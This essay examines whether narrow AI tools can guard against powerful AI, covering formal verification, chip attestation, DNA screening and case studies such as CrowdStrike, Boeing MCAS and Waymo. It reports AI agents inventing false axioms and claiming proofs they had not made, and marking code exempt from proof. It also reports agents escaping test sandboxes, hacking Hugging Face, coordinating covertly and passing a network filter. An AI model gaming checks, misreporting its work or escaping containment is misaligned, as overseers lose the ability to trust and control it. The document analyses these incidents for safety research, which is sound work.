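Classifying models by their origin could also be too strict. If a developer removed most other abilities from a specialist as durably as O'Brien and colleagues' filtering kept out dangerous biology, calling the result general would be hard to justify. An evaluator could test the removal by trying to restore those abilities with a fixed amount of retraining, and treat the model as narrow only if the attempt failed.

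### Narrow tools inside a larger system

A narrow model can also become part of a general system without changing. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Andres Bran et al., 2024) describes ChemCrow, which connected GPT-4 to 18 tools for jobs such as looking up molecules and planning reactions. GPT-4 could act on the reaction planner's suggestions, which had previously gone to a chemist. ChemCrow planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and had a robotic laboratory carry it out.

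The planner is as narrow as before, but the limit on the harm its mistakes can do has changed, because that limit depended partly on the chemist. Tests of the language model alone would also underrate the combination. Hendrycks and colleagues say that outside tools can hide a model's weaknesses and create an illusion of generality. That is a reasonable concern when measuring the model's intelligence, but anyone who wants to know what the system might do should test it with its tools.

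A developer might assemble a system from narrow models instead of training a general one. If they train 100 specialists with 9 × 10^21 operations each, the total is 9 × 10^23, but no single model reaches even the level at which supervision begins under MIRI's draft. The system will fall outside a computation threshold unless the rules add the parts together. Behavioural tests would catch it, but somebody has to run them on the finished system, and customers may connect the parts long after the developer has sold them.

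A sensible rule for composite systems would look for any part that chooses among the others, since that part could make a collection of services behave like an agent. Counting everything that is connected would catch too much, including the iPhone, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a narrow technology although its owner can use it for thousands of different jobs. The iPhone seems harmless in this respect because its owner decides which app to open and why, whereas in ChemCrow GPT-4 made those choices.

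### When the narrow model is the dangerous one

A narrow system can need as much attention as a broad one, although all these tests are based on the assumption that broader systems need more. Fabio Urbina and colleagues, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), describe a model that their company used to propose new medicines. It normally avoided molecules likely to be poisonous, but as an exercise they made it look for poisonous ones instead. In less than six hours on the company's server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

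The researchers made none of these molecules, and the toxicity figures were only predictions. Producing a chemical weapon would also take materials and skills that a list doesn't provide. Even so, the model does one job, would score close to zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, and ran on a single company server. Neither the European test nor California's would single it out, and MIRI's exemption for medical technology might well cover it.

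This was deliberate misuse, but a malfunction could produce the same kind of list. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a programming error had reversed the sign of a model's reward during overnight training, and by morning the model had learned to write sexually explicit text. Chemists who examined a drug-discovery program's molecules before making any would probably notice the same error, but an automated laboratory that made whatever the program ranked highest might not.

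President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate reporting threshold for biological models. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, roughly ten times both the order's biological threshold and the EU's threshold. But ESM3 does not meet the EU's second condition, because it generates proteins rather than language, pictures or video.

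A lower threshold for biology models is still a crude substitute for measuring danger. It applies equally to a model that designs enzymes for washing powder and one that could make a virus spread more easily, and it misses small models such as the one used by Urbina and colleagues.

### Listing the hazards instead

Regulators could instead name the capabilities they fear and test every system for them, however broad or narrow it is. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by defining "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from human-level AI. The first could engineer and produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and the second could carry out a complex attack on infrastructure such as a power grid. They note that such systems could arrive before or after human-level AI. Aguirre follows the same reasoning in wanting to regulate an expert virology system strictly, even if it is narrow.

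SB 53 does this only in part. It lists several kinds of catastrophe, including expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model that escapes its developer's control, and covers them if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But the list applies only to frontier models, so a small, specialised model that gave the same help would fall outside the law.

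A list of hazards is practical for a narrow tool. Evaluators can consider how each of the few things a protein model produces could do harm. A general agent has too many uses for that, and a list that covered biology, hacking and fraud could easily leave out the hazard that matters. Regulators can therefore still use a system's breadth to judge how far to trust its hazard list. A tool that does one thing might need only the list, while a general system would also need limits on its actions to cover unlisted harms.

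Even a short list depends on someone thinking of the hazard. Urbina and colleagues had spent years using computers to make drugs safer, but they say they had not thought about how their work could be misused until the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked them to speak about it.

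## Trials of narrow tools as defences against powerful AI

AI companies mostly train their general models to refuse dangerous requests and add trained filters to detect them, but the researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 report that people and attack programs can still consistently get past such safeguards. Narrower tools could instead keep a dangerous AI system, or a person using one, from getting what it would need, such as an exploitable software flaw, a large number of chips or a piece of DNA. Researchers have tested the software and DNA tools quite thoroughly, but the chip tools exist mainly as proposals and early products.

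### Programs that come with a proof

Many computer break-ins exploit programming errors that a mathematical proof could have ruled out. Such proofs have been rare because writing one usually takes far more work than writing the program. Language models can now do much of that work, and nobody has to trust them, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how often this works. "Vericoding" is their word for having a model write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. In one of their tasks, the program has to add two binary numbers. The specification requires the output to be a valid binary number whose value is the sum of the two inputs, and it leaves the method open. Each task runs as follows:

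1. The model receives the specification, with gaps where the program and the proof should go.
2. It fills the gaps.
3. A script searches the answer for known tricks, such as a command that makes the checker accept a step without proof.
4. The proof checker goes through the file.
5. If the answer passes both, the task counts as solved. If it doesn't, the model gets the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in all.

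The researchers tried nine models, which together solved 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. These figures count a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model for each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver works out many of the proof steps, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of them. The three sets of tasks also differed, so the percentages aren't a fair ranking of the languages.

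Newer models do much better. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, the best single model in 2025 solved 15%, and all nine models together solved 25%. *P³* (2026) reports between 68% and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on how the model planned its work. The two experiments used different software around the models, which may explain some of the improvement.

Most of these tasks involve a single short function. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) used 100 tasks from 11 existing software projects. The code was already written, and the AI only had to prove a statement about it. Without extra tools, two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, completed between 93 and 100 of the tasks, depending on the model. They completed between 82 and 89 under a stricter rule that rejects any proof relying on an unproved statement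 elsewhere in the project. The cheapest run of all 100 tasks cost $68.

Writing a whole project and proving it correct is harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 projects, each with several modules, and counted a project as solved only if the agent proved all its specifications. The best agent solved 27. Ten projects went unsolved by every agent, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for the proofs. The agents had most trouble with requirements that involved several modules. They tended to work on each proof separately instead of first proving general results they could use in many of them.

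The most practical demonstration so far concerns curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. Three people had spent five months proving it correct. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) report in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* that their system produced a new proof of the same code in 11.4 hours, for $467 in model fees. The comparison favours the AI, because the system started with the library's top-level requirements and a collection of trusted mathematical facts. But the system also verified a previously unverified implementation of ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, so it had no earlier proof of that code to copy.

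Cryptography is a favourable case because public standards define exactly what a cipher should output, and people can turn those standards into a specification fairly directly. Nobody has published a comparable standard for what an email program should do.

### Passing the check without doing the job

An earlier version of Sun and colleagues' system reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. People who audited the result found 11 proofs that relied on axioms the agent had made up, all but one of which were false. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs in other modules.

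The agent's instructions had forbidden both. They had also forbidden it to change the specification it was working on, and that rule, which a separate program enforced, held in all 451 rounds of work. Sun and colleagues then wrote programs to enforce the other rules too. Inability does not explain the cheating, since the same model, starting in a fresh session, found and proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. This is good evidence for using narrow tools as guards, because simple automatic checks succeeded where written instructions to a general model failed.

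Some rules are harder to automate. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified under Philipp's supervision at the German company secunet. Early on, an agent that couldn't complete some proofs told the checker to assume the missing facts, then reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this. The agent later began marking sections of code as exempt from proof. He couldn't ban exemptions altogether, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs them. A person still has to judge which exemptions are legitimate.

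An AI can also follow every rule and prove the wrong thing. Philipp's software passed 49,280 proof checks, but one agent had swapped two of the inputs used to make encryption keys. The specification didn't give their order, so no proof covered it. The program appeared to connect normally to a standard server, and the mistake was discovered only when the first encrypted message failed. In another module, ordinary tests with known answers revealed that an encoding routine was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones.

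The number 49,280 is also less impressive than it looks, because for most modules the checks showed only that the program would not crash or read outside its memory. Only a few had a proof that they computed the right answer.

The swapped ingredients were a fairly harmless mistake, because the program failed as soon as it had to work with another program that followed the standard. Gaps in a specification are more dangerous when they cause no visible failure. A program can meet a weak specification without doing its job, like the insulin pump that delivers no insulin. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of the original task. The sample was small, but the problem is common even in specifications that researchers prepared for a test.

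A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a program that compresses files, in Lean and proved the new version correct. According to slides from Lean (2026), the main theorem is that compressing any data up to a size limit and then decompressing it gives back the original. But a program that copied every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which can show whether the program compresses anything.

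AI systems can help people find some mistakes in specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the example program violated it. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method can find conflicts between statements, but people still have to notice missing requirements, because these don't conflict with anything.

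### Flaws underneath the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt, soon afterwards, to break the Lean version of zlib by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something fails. The attempt found a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write outside its own memory, in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. According to the blog jmason.ie (2026), the testing used Claude, and 105 million runs found no memory errors in the zlib code itself. The testing found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered, like the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in distributed systems. Many other programs rely on Lean's runtime, so a flaw there could expose all of them.

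The proof checker can also be wrong, and in 2026 people found serious bugs in Lean's. The July release notes from Lean (2026) describe a flaw in the *kernel*, the small central program that makes the final check of every proof. A malicious program could make it accept any theorem, including a false one. Ramana Kumar found the flaw, and the developers fixed it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. This second bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, including the one with July's fix. Neither account credits an AI with the discovery.

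A mathematician who is trying to prove something true will probably never trigger such a bug, but a checker used as a guard has to withstand submissions from an AI that may be looking for one. Running every proof through several checkers written by different people makes an attack harder but not impossible. At least three independent checkers exist for Lean. One of them, nanoda, did not have July's kernel flaw, but its developers had only just fixed a different bug in it, and Kumar demonstrated that a single false proof could exploit both bugs at once.

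### Chips that report on themselves

A proof checker protects software from being broken into. It does nothing to stop a company from secretly training a dangerous model, which is what governments would want to detect if they had agreed to limit training. *Attestation* might let them do so. A chip attests when it sends a signed statement about its own state, which someone elsewhere can verify without visiting the building:

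1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and certifies the public key that goes with it.
2. Before the chip runs a piece of software, it computes a *hash*, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the software gives a completely different hash.
3. An inspector sends the chip a random number, so that it can't reply with an old statement.
4. The chip signs the random number, the hashes and any counters it keeps, such as the number of operations it has performed.
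5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

The inspector can use the hashes to check what the chip is running and the counters to check how much. The delay before the reply limits where the chip can be, as in Aguirre's proposed locator.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is safe, so somebody has to have examined the program beforehand. To interpret the counters, the inspector also has to know which chips worked together. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second, together they pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in under 12 days, but each chip has done only about 10^21, which looks like a small job.

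Nvidia already sells data-centre chips that can prove to a customer that they are genuine and running the expected internal software, starting with the H100, announced in 2022. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had also built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its replies. These simple products show that the basic steps work, but Nvidia designed the first feature mainly for customers who want to keep their data secret from a cloud company. A treaty would need protection against the chip's owner, who may have the chip in a locked building for years.

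Physical access makes an attack much easier. In October 2025, Jalen Chuang and colleagues reported TEE.fail, an attack that used cheap equipment to extract attestation keys from an up-to-date server with an Intel processor. With those keys, they could make work on an Nvidia chip look protected when it wasn't. An inspector who relied on such a system would receive a false statement with a valid signature.

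Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a much stronger measure, which is to put a separate "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could report on the chip's work or block work that breaks an agreed rule. They expect most existing commercial designs to be too weak for this purpose, because chip companies hurry to release products and few buyers can judge how secure a chip is.

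Users of the system would have to trust that nobody hid a weakness in the design, that the factory built what was designed, and that nobody has altered the device since. Proofs can help with the first. Aarne and Petrie think engineers could formally verify the processor's logic and software, perhaps by building on seL4, but they consider the physical enclosure much harder to verify. For countries that don't trust each other, they suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A hidden weakness in one would be useless without a matching weakness in the other. But an accidental bug in either processor could also lock the device, and if the same bug affected every copy, a whole data centre might stop at once.

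To catch cheating at the factory, they suggest pulling out about one finished device in 1,000 for close inspection. If someone has tampered with *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance that sampling finds at least one altered device is 0.1% if there is only one, 63% if there are 1,000, and more than 99% if there are 5,000. Someone who wanted to train a large model in secret would need thousands of altered chips, so sampling would probably catch them. But Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a powerful model from a protected data centre might take only one compromised device. Sampling is almost no use against that, so the enclosure would have to prevent it.

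Most of this has not been built. Besides the processor and the enclosure, the plan requires an international body to monitor the factories, and a register of factories, data centres and relevant chips. A chip made without the mechanism can't attest to anything, so someone would also have to track the powerful chips that already exist. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would escape the system, and they count on the most dangerous models needing far more.

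Legislators have so far been less ambitious. In May 2025, US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of export-controlled AI chips to add a way to check where the chips are. The bill as introduced was aimed at smuggling. It would not make chips report what they were computing or how much, which is the information needed to enforce a limit on training.

### Screening orders for DNA

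Laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains how these companies look for dangerous orders. Software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It also compares the protein the sequence would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. The company reviews any close match. It also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

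This kind of screening has a clear purpose and a mechanism that people can explain in a sentence. It assumes that a dangerous sequence will resemble one already in the database. AI programs that design proteins weaken that assumption, because they can propose a protein that is similar in shape to a known dangerous one but has a rather different sequence.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used design programs to produce altered versions of known dangerous proteins on a computer, then submitted the sequences to the screening software that DNA companies use. Some of the altered sequences escaped detection. The researchers told the software's makers, who updated their tools to catch more of the sequences, though not all of them. The study didn't establish that any particular altered protein would be harmful, since a protein with the right predicted shape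 may still not work.

A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, is somewhat reassuring. It suggests that the design programs tested may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the updated software.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested whether a customer could avoid detection by ordering a redesigned sequence in pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences of concern, most of them redesigned, into about 700,000 fragments and added fragments from 1,036 harmless sequences. Two of the four updated tools recognised the fragments well without further changes. A third missed too many and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

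The researchers included a redesigned sequence only if at least three of the four tools had flagged it whole. The results therefore show that cutting up a recognisable sequence doesn't hide it well, but they don't cover sequences that the tools miss even when whole. Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening software or sell DNA, so they know the tools well but have an interest in the outcome. The researchers kept the detailed data private because it might help someone evade screening, and outsiders must apply to see it.

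False alarms matter because dangerous orders are presumably very rare. Suppose ten orders in a million are dangerous, and a tool catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million orders, it will flag about 10,000, of which about ten are dangerous. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of false alarms in a row may approve a dangerous order, and a company paying for all those reviews may make its tool less sensitive.

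Wittmann and colleagues found that the tools flag fewer fragments as the resemblance to natural sequences falls. This is predictable from how the tools work, so their makers can say in advance what would defeat them. If a design program could reliably produce working proteins with hardly any resemblance to natural ones, today's tools would be ineffective. Wittmann and colleagues think current programs mostly can't do this. The developers of a free automated screening system, described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, also expect better protein design to gradually make their system less useful.

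One possible replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, as the easiest case, and then moving on to the more complicated abilities of viruses and bacteria. Wittmann and colleagues report that no such tool is ready for use. It would probably depend on a trained model of how proteins work, and its makers would then find its mistakes much harder to explain than those of a database comparison. Screening might catch more threats this way, but it would be less transparent, so its limits would be harder to state than they are now.

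Better software also doesn't help if a company doesn't screen. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation on screening. A customer may still be able to find a supplier elsewhere, or buy a machine to make DNA in their own laboratory. The free system can run on such machines, and its developers hope that removing the cost will persuade governments to regulate if they have avoided doing so for fear of putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

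## What tools in real use have shown

Most of the defensive tools in these trials are too new to have a record in daily use, but older automated tools have one. After a bad failure, the people responsible or an official investigator sometimes publish enough for outsiders to understand what went wrong.

### A pattern file that stopped millions of computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that detects and blocks computer break-ins. Its sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can see every program start and every file change. A user can restart an ordinary program that crashes, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer.

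CrowdStrike updates the sensor with new versions of the software, which go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, it sends small files of patterns that describe suspicious behaviour. The sensor compares each pattern, field by field, with what is happening on the computer. A field can hold a specific value or a *wildcard*, which matches anything.

On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that engineers had added in February. It had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. This was harmless at first, because every pattern of that type had a wildcard in the last field and the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the new patterns in July required a specific value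 there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached into memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems crashed and restarted repeatedly. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the number at over 8.5 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took ten days to get about 99% of the sensors back online.

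The fault was in Falcon's pattern matcher, which is separate from its trained AI models and much easier to understand. Any of Falcon's engineers could have explained how the matcher worked. A proof that the code never reads outside its own memory would have ruled out this crash. Philipp's AI agents produced such proofs for most of their modules.

CrowdStrike had a program that checked each pattern file before release. It passed the file because it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field, as did the patterns that CrowdStrike had already released without trouble. Patterns with a wildcard there couldn't trigger the fault, so neither the tests nor the months of trouble-free use could have revealed it.

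The fault became a worldwide outage because CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once. It now sends new patterns to a small group first and widens the release in stages. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers and watched for crashes for an hour before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But CrowdStrike sends these files separately so it can respond quickly to new attacks, and a delay gives attackers an extra hour. Anyone who builds narrow defences against AI-run attacks will face the same trade-off. An hour's delay still seems worthwhile if it makes the worst case a hundred times smaller.

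### A flight-control function that relied on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. To fit them under the wings, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added a software function called MCAS. When a sensor showed that the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS tilted a surface on the tail to push the nose down.

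Two of these aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor falsely reported a dangerously high angle. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second, until the pilots could no longer recover. Each aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

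Before the 737 MAX, Boeing had built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The tanker's version takes readings from at least two sensors, acts only once per activation and with limited force, and stops when the pilot pulls back on the stick. On the 737 MAX, pulling back didn't stop MCAS, so the pilots had to cut the power to the tail surface.

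MCAS also became stronger during development. The first design for the 737 MAX worked only at high speed and moved the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate again for as long as the sensor's angle reading stayed high, so the total movement could be much larger.

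Boeing relied on the pilots to prevent a disaster. Its engineers expected a typical pilot to react to an unwanted activation in about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years without telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, because no rule specifically required it to.

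Many of the people who needed to understand MCAS did not, although its rule fits in a sentence. One Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. In 2016, another wrongly assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down at once if its data were faulty. The chief project engineer approved the design without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could act repeatedly. On the day Boeing approved the stronger version of MCAS, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know that MCAS had been made stronger.

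Boeing says it told regulators about MCAS many times, by name, and described it as new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing didn't hide the function from regulators, but accuses the company of playing it down to avoid the cost of extra certification and training.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to cut the power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention cutting the power, so the next crew didn't know about it.

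For MCAS, the list of possible failures that supporters of narrow tools ask for would have been short, with a bad sensor near the top. CNN later found at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. The fix was also simple. The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in late 2020, which is close to the tanker's, compares both sensors, acts once each time the angle rises too high, and lets the pilots overrule it with the control column.

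### Driverless cars and a crash rate without a mechanism

Driverless taxis are the opposite case, because nobody can fully explain how their networks work but people can count their crashes. Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the US. Its cars use trained networks to recognise what is on the road and predict what it will do next.

In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. They compared the cars' crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from 39% to 99%. Waymo put its total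 at 127 million miles by the end of September 2025.

Waymo's employees did the analysis, but US rules require companies to report driverless crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. Crashes by human drivers are harder to count, because drivers often don't report minor collisions and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. This is less of a problem for serious crashes, which usually involve the police.

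Even 127 million miles is too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the formula for a clean test record, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it has a lower death rate. Waymo's cars have already been in a few fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding human driver hit a line of stopped vehicles.

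The crash rate also applies only to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. The study covers ordinary streets, not motorways, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare. It averages over several versions of the software, and a new version could be worse than the old ones.

Some failures don't show up in crash rates. In late 2025, the Austin school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. None hit a child, but Waymo still had to recall its software. That December, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that staff were slow to answer, and cars stopped in junctions and worsened traffic jams. A fleet that is safer than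 human drivers on average can still stall across a city on the same evening, much as CrowdStrike's customers lost their computers on the same day.

A good record can also end suddenly. By October 2023, the cars of Waymo's rival Cruise had driven more than five million miles without human drivers. Then a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later closed the service. Pulling over might have been reasonable after a minor knock from another vehicle, but the car's designers had not prepared it for this case.

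Waymo's record is still good evidence that a narrow tool can be safer than the people it replaces, even if nobody understands how it works. Its safety is easier to measure because the job is narrow. Miles driven are fairly uniform, so crashes per mile is a meaningful measure, and somebody nearly always notices a serious crash. A general-purpose agent's tasks are not uniform in this way, since it may write a letter in one and alter a company's database in the next, and it may do damage that nobody discovers for months.

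### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The tests were supposed to have no connection to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models were running with reduced safeguards, presumably because OpenAI couldn't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to try.

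Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated without authorisation. People had assumed, without checking well enough, that separate environments would keep the agents apart. But the environments shared flawed infrastructure, which gave the agents a channel that the designers had not foreseen.

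Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of models escaping their test environments and failed to act on them. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible for the attack.

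Two other cases from 2026 involved different kinds of failure. On 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had misconfigured. The incidents went back to April, so a set-up mistake can apparently go undisclosed for months. On 20 September, according to OpenAI's account in a Press Trust of India report, an agent in training got past a network filter and reached an outside service. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models. The incident came less than a month after the company had described how it was strengthening its security.

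The agents in these cases were general-purpose systems, but the barriers around them were largely narrow tools. A network filter, for example, does one job, and engineers have understood how such filters work for decades. The barriers performed badly, and these incidents are some of the first real evidence of how narrow tools perform against capable AI systems.

CyberScoop's article *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the July attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better-behaved models might never have tested the barrier. But people want guards mainly for when a model misbehaves, so a guard that works only with well-behaved models is of little use.

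### Whether to blame the tools or the way people used them

These cases may suggest that people are bad at judging whether they understand a tool. CrowdStrike's engineers understood pattern matching, and Boeing's understood the rule in MCAS, but at each company several rounds of checking failed to correct a false belief about an important detail. The tools' simplicity may have made things worse by making close inspection seem unnecessary. CrowdStrike released its pattern files to everyone at once because it treated them as data rather than software, and the FAA gave MCAS less attention because Boeing presented it as an addition to an existing function. By contrast, hardly anyone was willing to trust the networks in driverless cars based on an explanation, so companies and regulators had to count crashes.

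The other reading is that the tools were sound enough in principle, but people used them without checking the whole system. This is close to Dobbe's view of safety. It explains why engineers could say afterwards exactly what would have prevented each accident, and why the repairs were as small as a check on the length of a list, a staged release, or a comparison between two sensors. Nobody has found such an easy repair for KataGo's weakness, although researchers have known about it since 2022.

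The second reading fits CrowdStrike and Boeing better. Both accidents began with a specific, ordinary fault, and a Boeing employee had asked the right question almost three years before the first crash. But this reading also weakens much of the appeal of narrow tools, which is that people can check one small thing thoroughly and then rely on it. If the harm depends on the kernel underneath, the release schedule and what the pilots have read, people have to check all of those too, and recheck them whenever one changes.

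The comparison with aircraft design is less reassuring about the escaped agents. An aircraft designer can list the ways a sensor might fail because the sensor doesn't look for the designer's mistakes, but an agent that is good at breaking into computers may. A checklist or a second reviewer might catch a misconfigured test, but an unforeseen channel is harder to deal with. The safest response is probably to leave fewer channels, for instance by running the most dangerous tests on machines with no physical connection to any outside network, even though this makes the tests slower and less realistic.

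### Failures that people report and successes that they don't

A few accidents can show how tools fail but not how often. Investigators write hundreds of pages about an aircraft that crashes, but they don't report on the automatic functions that worked on every other flight that day. CrowdStrike's sensor has presumably stopped many attacks, but its report on the outage doesn't include a count of them, so nobody can use it to work out whether the tool did more good than harm. Famous accidents are also unusually large, which makes the average failure look worse than it is.

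The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because a near miss may look like a success. The miscount in CrowdStrike's sensor had been there since February, and each harmless release made the sensor seem safe. The Lion Air flight on the day before the crash reached its destination. The warning may be lost if nobody investigates a flight that lands or a test that ends with a normal score.

Most of these accounts also come from people with an interest in them. CrowdStrike analysed its failure itself, though it hired two outside companies to review its code. OpenAI asked METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the July attack, but it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By OpenAI's own account, the behaviour had begun in May. OpenAI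 (2026) disclosed that CrowdStrike was one of the outside advisers it hired to check its understanding of what the models had done.

METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would search the training data for similar incidents to learn how often the behaviour had occurred before anyone noticed it. They could also remove parts of the data, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour disappeared. That would be closer to an air accident investigation, in which officials examine the wreckage themselves instead of relying on the manufacturer's summary.

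Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. Waymo can publish a failure rate because it records every mile. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, but not how many test runs stayed inside their barriers. From reports of failures alone, a regulator can't tell whether these barriers fail once in a hundred runs or once in a million.
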